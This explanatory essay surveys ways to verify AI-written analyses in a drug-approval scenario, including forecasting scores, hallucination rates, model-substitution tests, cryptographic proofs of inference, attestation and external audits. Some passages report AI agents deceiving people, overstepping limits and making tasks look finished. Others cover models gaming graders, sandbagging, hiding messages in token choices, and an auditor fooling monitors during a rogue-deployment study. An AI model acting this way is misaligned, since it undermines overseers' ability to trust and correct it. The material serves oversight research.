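Gorbett and colleagues also have a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The tester gives both checkers a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both checkers accept both claims, they must have shared an error, whichever claim is true. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is therefore a minimum for how often the checkers falsely agree.

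Suppose two checkers both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The test shows that they share errors on at least 6% of pairs, but it can't distinguish the other four errors from correct answers. When the researchers adjusted for models' tendency to say yes, the test detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts, depending on the dataset. If B's assistant and C's model both accept that twelve weeks is long enough for liver damage to appear, and both reject the opposite claim, the test will not detect an error.

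## Track records and tests of honest reasoning

A mistake that all three models share, such as the claim about twelve weeks, may still show up in patients' health after the drug goes on sale. To build a track record, someone records a reasoner's predictions, waits for outcomes like these and scores the predictions against them. Nobody has to read the reasoning, so the method works even on a model whose developer withholds its raw traces.

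### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. If one new drug in ten causes liver injury, a model that assigns every drug a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish dangerous drugs from safe ones.

The Brier score takes account of both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. Here are some invented forecasts for the year after approval:

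| Question | Outcome | A's model | Squared error | B's assistant | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than ten reports of liver injury? | No | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0 |
| Follow-up study finished on time? | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| Liver warning in another country? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.64 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.047** | | **0.213** |

B's assistant was exactly right twice, but one confident mistake gave it much the worse score. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. (Three questions are far too few to show which is the better forecaster.)

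The squaring matters because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*. Its expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the term before it is smallest when *p* = *q*. A forecaster that believes the probability is 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 if it states 70%, and 0.30 if it states 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If the error weren't squared, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so it would do better by exaggerating.

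### Where AI forecasting stands

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare a team of the ten best AI bots with ten professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the scoring. If an event happens, the bot team's score for that question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

A bot team that said 80% when the professionals said 70% would score about +13. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

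Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots averaged −0.26 per question against the professionals, which means they gave the actual outcomes roughly 0.3% less probability. A year earlier they scored −20.03, or about 18% less probability. If the two teams were equally good, there would be a 93.5% chance of a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring.

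The summer Metaculus Cup is a separate contest open to people and machines. Bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second.

Results from another test, ForecastBench, support the same conclusion. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports October 2025 Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. By July 2026, the organisation that runs the test had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

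### How often models guess

A relying party also wants to know whether a model admits ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions in six areas, including health and law. The testing firm defines a model's hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Its October article on Gemini 4 Carbon gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon's rate at medium effort is also 4%.

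Astra's 59% hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly, not by all its answers. Claude Fable 5.2 shows the difference. At maximum effort it answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest figure of any model. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57% (12 out of 21), yet about 87% of its answers that are simply right or wrong are right (79 out of 91).

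A hypothetical model that knew only half the answers but had a hallucination rate of 4% would get 2% of all the questions wrong, and about 96% of the answers it gave would be right. A regulator that can pass unanswered questions to a pharmacologist might prefer that model to Fable.

If a test gives a point for a right answer and takes nothing off for a wrong one, a model should always guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests like this encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing improves a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% sure. A regulator might consider a wrong answer nine times as bad as a right one is good, in which case the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

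It also matters who keeps the record. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed the model's hallucination rate in its announcement from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours. The figure for the model's predecessor fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. The corrections may well have been right. Fortune could trace them because an internet archive had saved the earlier versions.

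### What a score says about a new question

Suppose A's model was right in 97 of its last 100 safety analyses. A standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on similar drugs runs from about 92% to 99%. The bigger uncertainty is whether the next drug is similar.

A good track record may only reflect easy cases. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The solution is to compare forecasters on the same questions, as Metaculus does. The regulator would do this by giving A's old cases to other models and to pharmacologists.

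The forecasting tournaments also use questions that resolve quickly. Questions in the spring tournament covered events such as Tesla's deliveries that quarter and the price of petrol in April. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. Good Judgment sells human superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point is sound. Some harms from a drug, for example, take years to appear.

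Forecasters can also score well by copying. On some ForecastBench questions, they receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than that price, and that none had beaten it after allowing for the number of comparisons. Copying an accurate price produces accurate forecasts, but the regulator has no market price for the liver risk of an unapproved drug.

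A track record reflects a model's settings and tools as well as the model itself. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran GPT-5.1 with the same prompt at two levels of reasoning effort. Scored against the other entrants that Metaculus ran, it averaged 11.3 points at the higher level and 4.6 at the standard one. The winning bot combined several research tools and merged forecasts from repeated runs. The regulator would therefore need to know that A had used the same model, settings and tools for the liver analysis as for the 100 earlier ones.

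The most relevant record would come from past drugs. The regulator could give A's model only the evidence available when each drug came up for approval, then compare its conclusions with what happened to patients. But the model may have read about the outcome during training. FutureSearch, a company that tests models on past questions, checked a sample of Claude Opus 5's search queries for signs of this and found none. It still could not rule out that a model trained closer to the events did better research because it knew the surrounding news. Using drugs approved after the model's training would reduce this risk, but there are fewer of them and their outcomes are less certain.

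So the tournament results are a reason to take AI forecasts of near-term public events about as seriously as professionals' forecasts. They are much weaker evidence about whether A's model judged the four patients correctly.

### A standard for truthful AI

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues (2021) proposed holding AI systems to more precise standards of truthfulness than people face under laws against perjury, fraud and defamation. They distinguished honesty, which means asserting only what you believe, from truthfulness, which means not asserting falsehoods. Outsiders can test a model's truthfulness without knowing what it believes.

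No system can avoid every error, so the proposed standard is to avoid *negligent* falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The claim about twelve weeks is negligent if a search of the medical literature would have shown that drugs like this one often damage the liver after six months, even if A's model believed the claim. It is only mistaken if nobody could have known.

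Certification bodies would test systems before release, and adjudication bodies would rule on disputed statements afterwards. A system could meet the standard and still mislead. For instance, A's model could truthfully write that none of the four patients needed a transplant, leaving readers to infer that their injuries were mild. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* discusses misleading implications like this one and falsehoods that fall just short of negligence. It expects both from systems whose training gives them an incentive to mislead users, and it considers such incentives normal.

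Evans and colleagues also worry that political interests could capture the bodies that decide what is true and use them for censorship and propaganda. In an online discussion of *Truthful AI*, participants considered making the standards voluntary and letting several evaluation bodies compete. One replied that competition might just divide the internet into camps, each with its own official beliefs. In drug regulation, capture by the industry is the more likely danger, and competition among certifiers could make it worse if companies chose the most lenient one.

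### Public records of reliability

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes several tools that would make it easier to see who can be trusted. One, called reliability tracking, would rate public figures and organisations on their past statements. The operator would collect the statements, take a sample, and sort it into factual claims, predictions and promises. An AI system would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what the speaker did. Users would see a separate rating for each type of statement and could adjust the method.

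Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, so the technology is less of an obstacle than persuading people to use and trust the ratings. Unreliable speakers would have reason to attack the ratings or set up rival ones. They could also game the ratings by saying only safe, boring things or by deleting old claims that turned out to be wrong. Forethought suggests also tracking who says interesting things and who deletes statements. Tracking deletions seems workable, but what counts as interesting is a matter of taste, and speakers could game that rating too.

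Forethought also proposes a public set of tests for AI systems' epistemic virtues, such as calibration, clarity and resistance to flattery. An organisation would maintain the tests and publish rankings that journalists could use. In a "flip test", the tester changes only whose side a position is on. For example, B's assistant could review the same liver analysis twice, once labelled as A's work and once as B's. If it rated the version labelled as B's more favourably, that would be evidence of bias. To test precision, the tester would list every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model and check each one. This might catch the misleading sentence about transplants.

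Developers could train their models on the published tests, and a model that recognised a test might behave better during it. Forethought recommends changing the methods from time to time. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions secret, which helps to detect training on the public ones. When it compared 86 models' scores on the two sets in October, the average difference was only 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

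The most ambitious proposal is a shared record that links each claim to its evidence. Software would break documents into single claims, trace each claim's citations back to the original data and rate every link. A public repository would store the results, and users could endorse or dispute individual links. In the drug case, the assistant could go from "the drug does not raise the risk of liver injury" to the statistical analysis, and from there to the hospital readings. Forethought would treat AI answers without sources as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to build models that cite sources.

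People could game the record by creating groups of sources that cite one another. Forethought wants the software to look for these groups, but AI has made it easy to produce many documents that look independent. Honest errors would also build up. If the software follows each link correctly 95% of the time, it will follow a whole chain of five links correctly only about 77% of the time.

AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) is already a small record of this type, linking archived news reports to forecasts about AI by named people. In October it linked an article about a study of coding agents to a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code. The study found that the agents produced more code but not more finished software. A reader can check the quotation, but has to judge whether that finding counts against a forecast about the *amount* of code.

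### Questions with no timely answer

All these scores need a right answer to compare with, but for many important questions nobody will have one in time. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the patient who drank heavily if he hadn't taken the drug. People may never agree on whether an analysis focused on the right risks or made a hard decision clearer.

Until outcomes are known, the obvious thing for the developer of a reasoning tool to measure is whether users or AI graders find its output helpful. If the developer then trains the tool to score well on this measure, it will learn to write what *sounds* clarifying. Users may not notice, because they too can judge only by how the output sounds. By the time any outcomes arrive, users may trust the tool enough to keep trusting it even if the outcomes are poor.

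There is some evidence for this worry. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a model trained to satisfy a weaker judge learned to fool it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is consistent with the experiment.

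For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust, or labelling the claim as controversial. Labelling is honest, but it leaves the claim unscored. If users choose the sources, the score measures agreement with those sources. The regulator could reasonably choose its own pharmacology references, but if they contained an outdated threshold, a model that repeated it would get full marks.

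Some tests of reasoning don't require knowing the right answer. The flip test can expose bias towards B even if nobody learns whether the drug is safe. Evaluators can also apply Evans and colleagues' standard of negligence before the outcome is known, because it concerns what a system could have known at the time. But a model can pass every flip test by being wrong in the same way each time, and judgements of negligence are only as reliable as the evaluators who make them. These methods can therefore give the regulator reason to reject an analysis, but not enough reason to accept one.

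Forethought also argues that a test of epistemic virtue can be useful without capturing everything that matters. This is plausible while people use the test only to compare models. But Forethought hopes developers will use such tests to train better models, and this training would teach a model to score well by sounding clear even when it is wrong. Changing the tests would slow this down, but it wouldn't help if every version rewarded sounding clear.

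The most useful approach is probably to turn part of a long-term question into predictions that people can check sooner. The regulator could require A's model to include some in its analysis, such as how many patients in the follow-up study will have raised enzymes after six months, and score them as results came in. It should also publish how much of the analysis these predictions cover, so that readers don't mistake a good score on a few easy predictions for evidence that the whole analysis is sound. The scores would still arrive too late for the original decision. Because developers release new models every few months, the scores would also often be for a model that A had already replaced, so the regulator would learn more about A than about the model writing A's next analysis.

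## Cryptographic and hardware evidence of which model ran

Even if developer A's model has a good track record, the regulator can't tell whether that model wrote the liver analysis. A could have used a compressed copy or a different model that was cheaper to run. If A later hands over a log of the model's work, the regulator can't tell whether anyone has edited it.

A mismatch can come from a bug rather than fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing the most likely next tokens, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

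### Detecting a substitute from its text

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat substitution as a statistical question of whether the advertised model could plausibly have produced a set of replies. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, but accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Asking a model its name doesn't help much either, because a quantised copy gives the same name and a provider can tell any model to give a false one. A dishonest provider could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

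In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to leading models and that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model listings from three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, and 11 failed. In tests where they knew which model was running, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the 11 failures.

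The tool's guesses about which model had replaced the advertised one are less convincing. It identified two GPT-5 listings as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but those listings scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small could hardly do so well, so the tool probably named the wrong substitute.

Passing the fingerprint test didn't guarantee normal performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning to save money.

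*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for detecting providers that substitute another model only some of the time. The test measures how surprising each reply would be coming from the advertised model, adjusts for settings that affect all the replies, and counts those that are still very surprising. With 200 requests, it usually caught a provider that replaced 10% of replies, and it flagged honest providers no more than 6.9% of the time. But in one setting it never detected replies from the previous release of the same model. The tester needs the advertised model's weights, which A doesn't publish. A test of 200 replies also provides little evidence about which model wrote a particular liver analysis.

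### Commitments and signatures

The easiest evidence for A to supply uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same string.

Suppose A's model predicts that 14 patients in the follow-up study will have raised enzymes, but the company wants to keep the figure private until the study ends. A picks a long random string, *r*, and publishes only

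*C* = hash(*r*, "14 patients")

After the study, A reveals *r* and the prediction. The regulator hashes them and checks that the result is *C*. A can't pretend that the prediction was 9, because it would need a different *r* that gave the same *C* when hashed with 9.

Without the random string, anyone could hash "0 patients", "1 patient" and so on until one matched. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) describes a similar case from November. Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed on an unreleased Anthropic paper, posted a hash of its title so he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono recovered the title by getting AI models to guess plausible ones.

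A could still cheat by publishing commitments to several predictions and revealing only the one that came true. The regulator should therefore require a single registered commitment for each question.

Commitments also protect logs. A builds a Merkle tree by hashing every record, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. If A publishes the root for 1,024 records, it can later prove that a given record was among them by supplying the record and ten other hashes. Changing any record would change the root, but the root doesn't show that the records were true when A wrote them.

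A digital signature links the analysis to A. A signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An auditor could likewise sign a hash of the weights it examined. The recipient has to trust that nobody has stolen the keys, but the added computation is negligible. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to every intermediate value in a model's computation took 5.8 milliseconds. But A could still publish the hash of one model and run another.

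### Running the model again

An auditor with A's weights could check which model ran by repeating some of the computation. But two honest runs can differ, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. In a common 16-bit format, adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in that order gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,504 after rounding, so the total is 0. The order depends on the server's hardware and how many requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one Qwen model produced 80 different replies, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time.

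Their method tolerates this noise. When a model samples its next token, the software typically adds a random number to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. If the auditor knows the seed that generated the random numbers, it can feed the finished text back through the model and recompute the totals. Suppose A's text has "mild" where the auditor's run picks "moderate". A gap of 0.01 between the two words' totals could easily be rounding, while a gap of 3 suggests a different model or different settings.

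More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy quantised to 4 bits. It adds no work for the provider, and the auditor's run takes less computing power than the original because a model can process finished text three to five times as fast as it writes. Rechecking 1% of A's output would therefore take about 0.2% to 0.3% of the computing power that A used to write all of it.

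A determined cheat could exploit any tolerance by hiding messages in token choices that pass as rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that tolerance is often unnecessary. Standard software gave bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests were the same, except in a few routines for quantised models that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so it is the only extra number the provider has to log at each step.

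The auditor may not need the same hardware. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the matrix multiplications of three generations of Nvidia chips exactly on an ordinary processor. Cankaya exactly reproduced a complete pass through a model in the same way, though the model had only 4 billion weights.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Re-execution requires A to give somebody its weights. With attestation, the weights can stay on A's servers, and a chip provides signed evidence of what ran there. The model runs in a secure enclave, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates even from the machine's owner. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs that hash with a key certified by the manufacturer. It also signs a fresh random number from the regulator, so that A can't replay an old attestation. If the software checks the hash of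 the weights before it loads them, the regulator can compare that hash with the one the auditor signed.

The regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever read the software. It also has to trust that the chip's key is secret and that A hasn't tampered with the chip. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the vendor's guarantee for Nvidia's H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This matters because A would have the chip in its own building.

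Companies already use attestation. According to a 2025 Google document quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a server in Google's Private AI Compute service gets credentials only after its attestation matches "internal reference values". This lets Google check its own machines, but an outsider would need to know those values and which software they correspond to. Cai and colleagues report that secure hardware slows a model down less than mathematical proofs do. The exact difference matters little to the regulator because those proofs still take so much computation.

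### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof would let A show that a model with committed weights produced a given text from a given prompt, without revealing the weights or relying on a chip. The prover first turns the model into whole-number arithmetic, which removes the rounding problem. It then commits to every intermediate value and proves that they satisfy the equations that define the model. The verifier checks a random combination of the equations instead of each one, and a single false value will almost certainly make this check fail. In practice the prover gets the random numbers by hashing its own earlier commitments, so it can't choose them and no verifier has to be present.

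*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, November 2026) introduced a system called FlashProve. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) described another system and compared the two. The cost ratio for FlashProve comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion weights, 16 billion of them active per token | Qwen models with about 32 billion weights |
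| Cost compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | A whole reply, including random sampling |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Progress has been fast. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) put the cost of zkLLM, an older system, at 249 to 341 times that of running a model with only 7 billion weights. Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request costs about six cents. Still, a sixty-page analysis probably runs to about 40,000 tokens, more than either system has handled at once. Sable would also expose A's weights after roughly 20,000 proofs, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

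A would have to serve the whole-number version of its model, because the proof applies to that version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gives the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. On two standard tests, its versions of the newer Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals, which suggests most of the differences are harmless.

Spot checks take less computation than full proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the server commits to all its intermediate values and then reveals a randomly chosen path through the network for checking. This takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. However, checking one path would probably miss a small change, and it reveals some of the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested proofs of randomly chosen layers on a Llama model with 70 billion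 weights, but only in a single run.

### A genuine analysis can still be wrong

Suppose A supplies a perfect proof that its audited model wrote every word of the liver analysis. If the analysis contains the false claim that twelve weeks is long enough for liver damage to appear, the proof shows only that the audited model made the mistake. All the evidence in this section concerns where reasoning came from, and it makes a conclusion more likely to be true only if the regulator already has some reason to trust the model.

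The proof also doesn't show whether the company discarded other analyses. If A's model would call the drug safe in only 10% of runs, 22 runs would give the company a 90% chance of getting at least one favourable analysis, and the proof for that run would be valid. Sable's design lets the client help set the random seed, which stops the server from choosing a favourable one, but the company could still reword its prompt and try again. The regulator could prevent this by submitting the prompt and trial data to A's model directly, or by requiring a log of every run, with its root published in advance.

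### Whether the cryptography still holds

AI systems found important results in cryptography in 2026, so the assumptions behind these tools need checking. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattices, the grid-like structures behind much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. The model found a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems far faster than experts had thought possible. Aaronson concludes that these problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, but says the algorithm is too slow to be practical. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) says the results don't break lattice-based cryptography.

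FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions and error-correcting codes, so the lattice results don't affect them. Attestation depends on signatures, which are more exposed. A large quantum computer could forge the kinds commonly used today, and one of the main replacements, the US standard ML-DSA, is built on lattices.

Two days after Anthropic's papers appeared, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant cryptography. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), the agency's warning concerned separate weaknesses that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had found. As of 5 December, nobody had publicly broken any encryption in use, but the two companies haven't published those weaknesses, so outsiders can't tell which systems they affect. A regulator that may need to prove in twenty years who wrote an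 analysis should store a hash of it with several independent bodies now, rather than rely on one signature.

### Testing a rival's model in private

Enclaves could also help with the earlier problem in the drug case, where B can't examine A's model without getting its weights, and A could train its model on B's test questions if it saw them. The two companies could agree on a testing program and both read its code. After each had checked the enclave's attestation, A would send the enclave the key to its weights and B would send the key to its questions. The program would run the test, release only an agreed result, such as "found 160 of 200 planted errors", and delete everything else. It would attach the hash of the weights to the result, so that A couldn't submit its best model for testing and use another for the liver analysis.

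The program must release only a narrow result, because B could use A's full answers to train its own model. Even plain scores would reveal something about A's model if B could run thousands of tests.

*Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* cites a precedent from nuclear disarmament. In 2014, researchers at Princeton showed how an inspector could pass neutrons through a trusted warhead and a disputed one to learn whether they matched, without learning either design. The essay argues that refusing a check amounts to a confession if the check demonstrably exposes nothing that an organisation may rightly keep secret. That might be fair once such a check exists, but for now a developer could reasonably doubt that any enclave would protect its most valuable asset, so the regulator shouldn't infer much from a refusal.

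### What states would need

Governments that sign an agreement on AI face the same problem with more at stake. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which agreements states could verify. It deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread training across many small data centres and that armies would use AI for secret work.

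They found that agreements to pool resources can be verified today. Rules about what data centres may compute can't be verified yet, but could be with about five years of serious effort. Under one scheme, states would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a jointly verified data centre that could run checks on secret material and release only the results. Rules for AI-enabled weapons would stay hard to verify, because the devices move around and armies won't open them to inspection.

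Harack and colleagues focus on chips because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical objects that inspectors can find and control. Ordinary attestation wouldn't be enough between rival governments, since neither is likely to trust a key that a company in the other's country put into a chip. Both would need to inspect the hardware as well as the code. They would also need evidence that no forbidden job ran, because proof that a data centre ran a permitted job doesn't rule out a forbidden one on the machines next to it.

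### Agents that read each other's source code

Game theorists have studied a more ambitious use of verification, in which agents cooperate because they have read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the players are programs that can read each other's code before moving, a programmer can submit one that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. When both programmers submit this program, the two copies cooperate, and neither programmer can gain by changing their copy, because the other copy would then defect.

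That program does not cooperate with one that differs by a single space. A more flexible program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. With enough time to search, two such programs cooperate even if their code differs. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this reasoning valid even though it looks circular.

Language models are a long way from this. Their behaviour depends on billions of weights, along with prompts and tools, and nobody knows how to prove what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation. An agent could run a copy of the other model and watch its behaviour, but the copy might recognise the test. Another suggestion is that the two agents build a joint successor in a place both can observe and let it act for them. They would still have to agree on its goals and verify that it had them.

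An agent that has read another agent's code also needs to know that this is the code that will run. Attestation could help, but it covers only the machine that supplies it. The other agent could keep a promise on that machine and break it with a second program elsewhere. One proposed defence is to give the other agent puzzles hard enough to use up all its spare computing power, but this works only if the first agent knows how much computing power the other has.

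## How outside auditors examine developers and their models

Proof that an audited model wrote the liver analysis is worth little if the audit was poor. Auditors can see things that developer A would never show to a competitor's assistant, such as unreleased models, training records and internal documents. When they publish an opinion, the regulator benefits from evidence it can't see, but it still has to judge how much the auditors saw and how free they were to report it.

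### One audit from question to opinion

In an early 2026 pilot that became its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines this as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' chains of thought and see non-public information, including how staff used the agents.

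METR tested what the agents could do with six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. To find out what agents might attempt, METR collected incidents from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or make it look finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

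To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes. A model's chain of thought is the equivalent of those notes, so METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for models of the time to beat.

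METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but, according to METR, had no editorial control. METR's published opinion was that agents "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

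That opinion rests partly on information about the models' architecture, which showed that none of the companies' most capable models could do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This premise already looks weaker, because in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can do far more unwritten reasoning than earlier models. The opinion may still be right about the models METR examined, but a reader shouldn't apply it to Astra.

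An auditor can also review a developer's own argument instead of running tests. In May, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covers catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development (METR, 2026). In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that Anthropic's report does not adequately support its conclusion. A survey about how people used the model provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

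Anthropic's conclusion could still be true despite this opinion. Similarly, an auditor who doesn't know whether the drug is dangerous could fault the liver analysis for assuming that twelve weeks is long enough.

### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor who can only query a model can show that it does something, but not that it never would. Query access doesn't require the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. An auditor could give A's model 200 old safety analyses and count its mistakes. A low count would be good evidence that the model would do well on similar analyses, provided that A gave the auditor the same model it gives its customers.

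Raw traces can reveal reasons that the answer leaves out. For instance, a trace might show that A's model noticed the trial was short and decided not to mention it. A trace without such a remark proves less, because the model may not have written down all its reasoning.

An auditor with access to the weights can examine activations, remove safeguards and retrain the model to bring out abilities it has concealed. These methods help estimate the worst a model could do, but they can fail. Even with retraining, the investigators in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game misjudged most of the models.

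Documents and interviews are the best evidence of what the developer did. If developer A rewarded its model for analyses that won regulators' approval, an auditor might discover this from training records in an afternoon, but might miss it even after sending the model thousands of queries. Interviews can also point an auditor to problems it didn't know to look for.

An auditor with full access to one model can still reach a wrong conclusion about its developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an abstraction error in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor might clear A's main model when the pharmaceutical company used a version that A had fine-tuned for it. Or A might have kept the same weights but changed the model's instructions, search sources or filters since the audit. Components that are safe alone can also be dangerous together, and a developer may protect its public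 service well but its weights poorly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole developer, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
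|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries, chains of thought, a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
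| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Compromised hardware or monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
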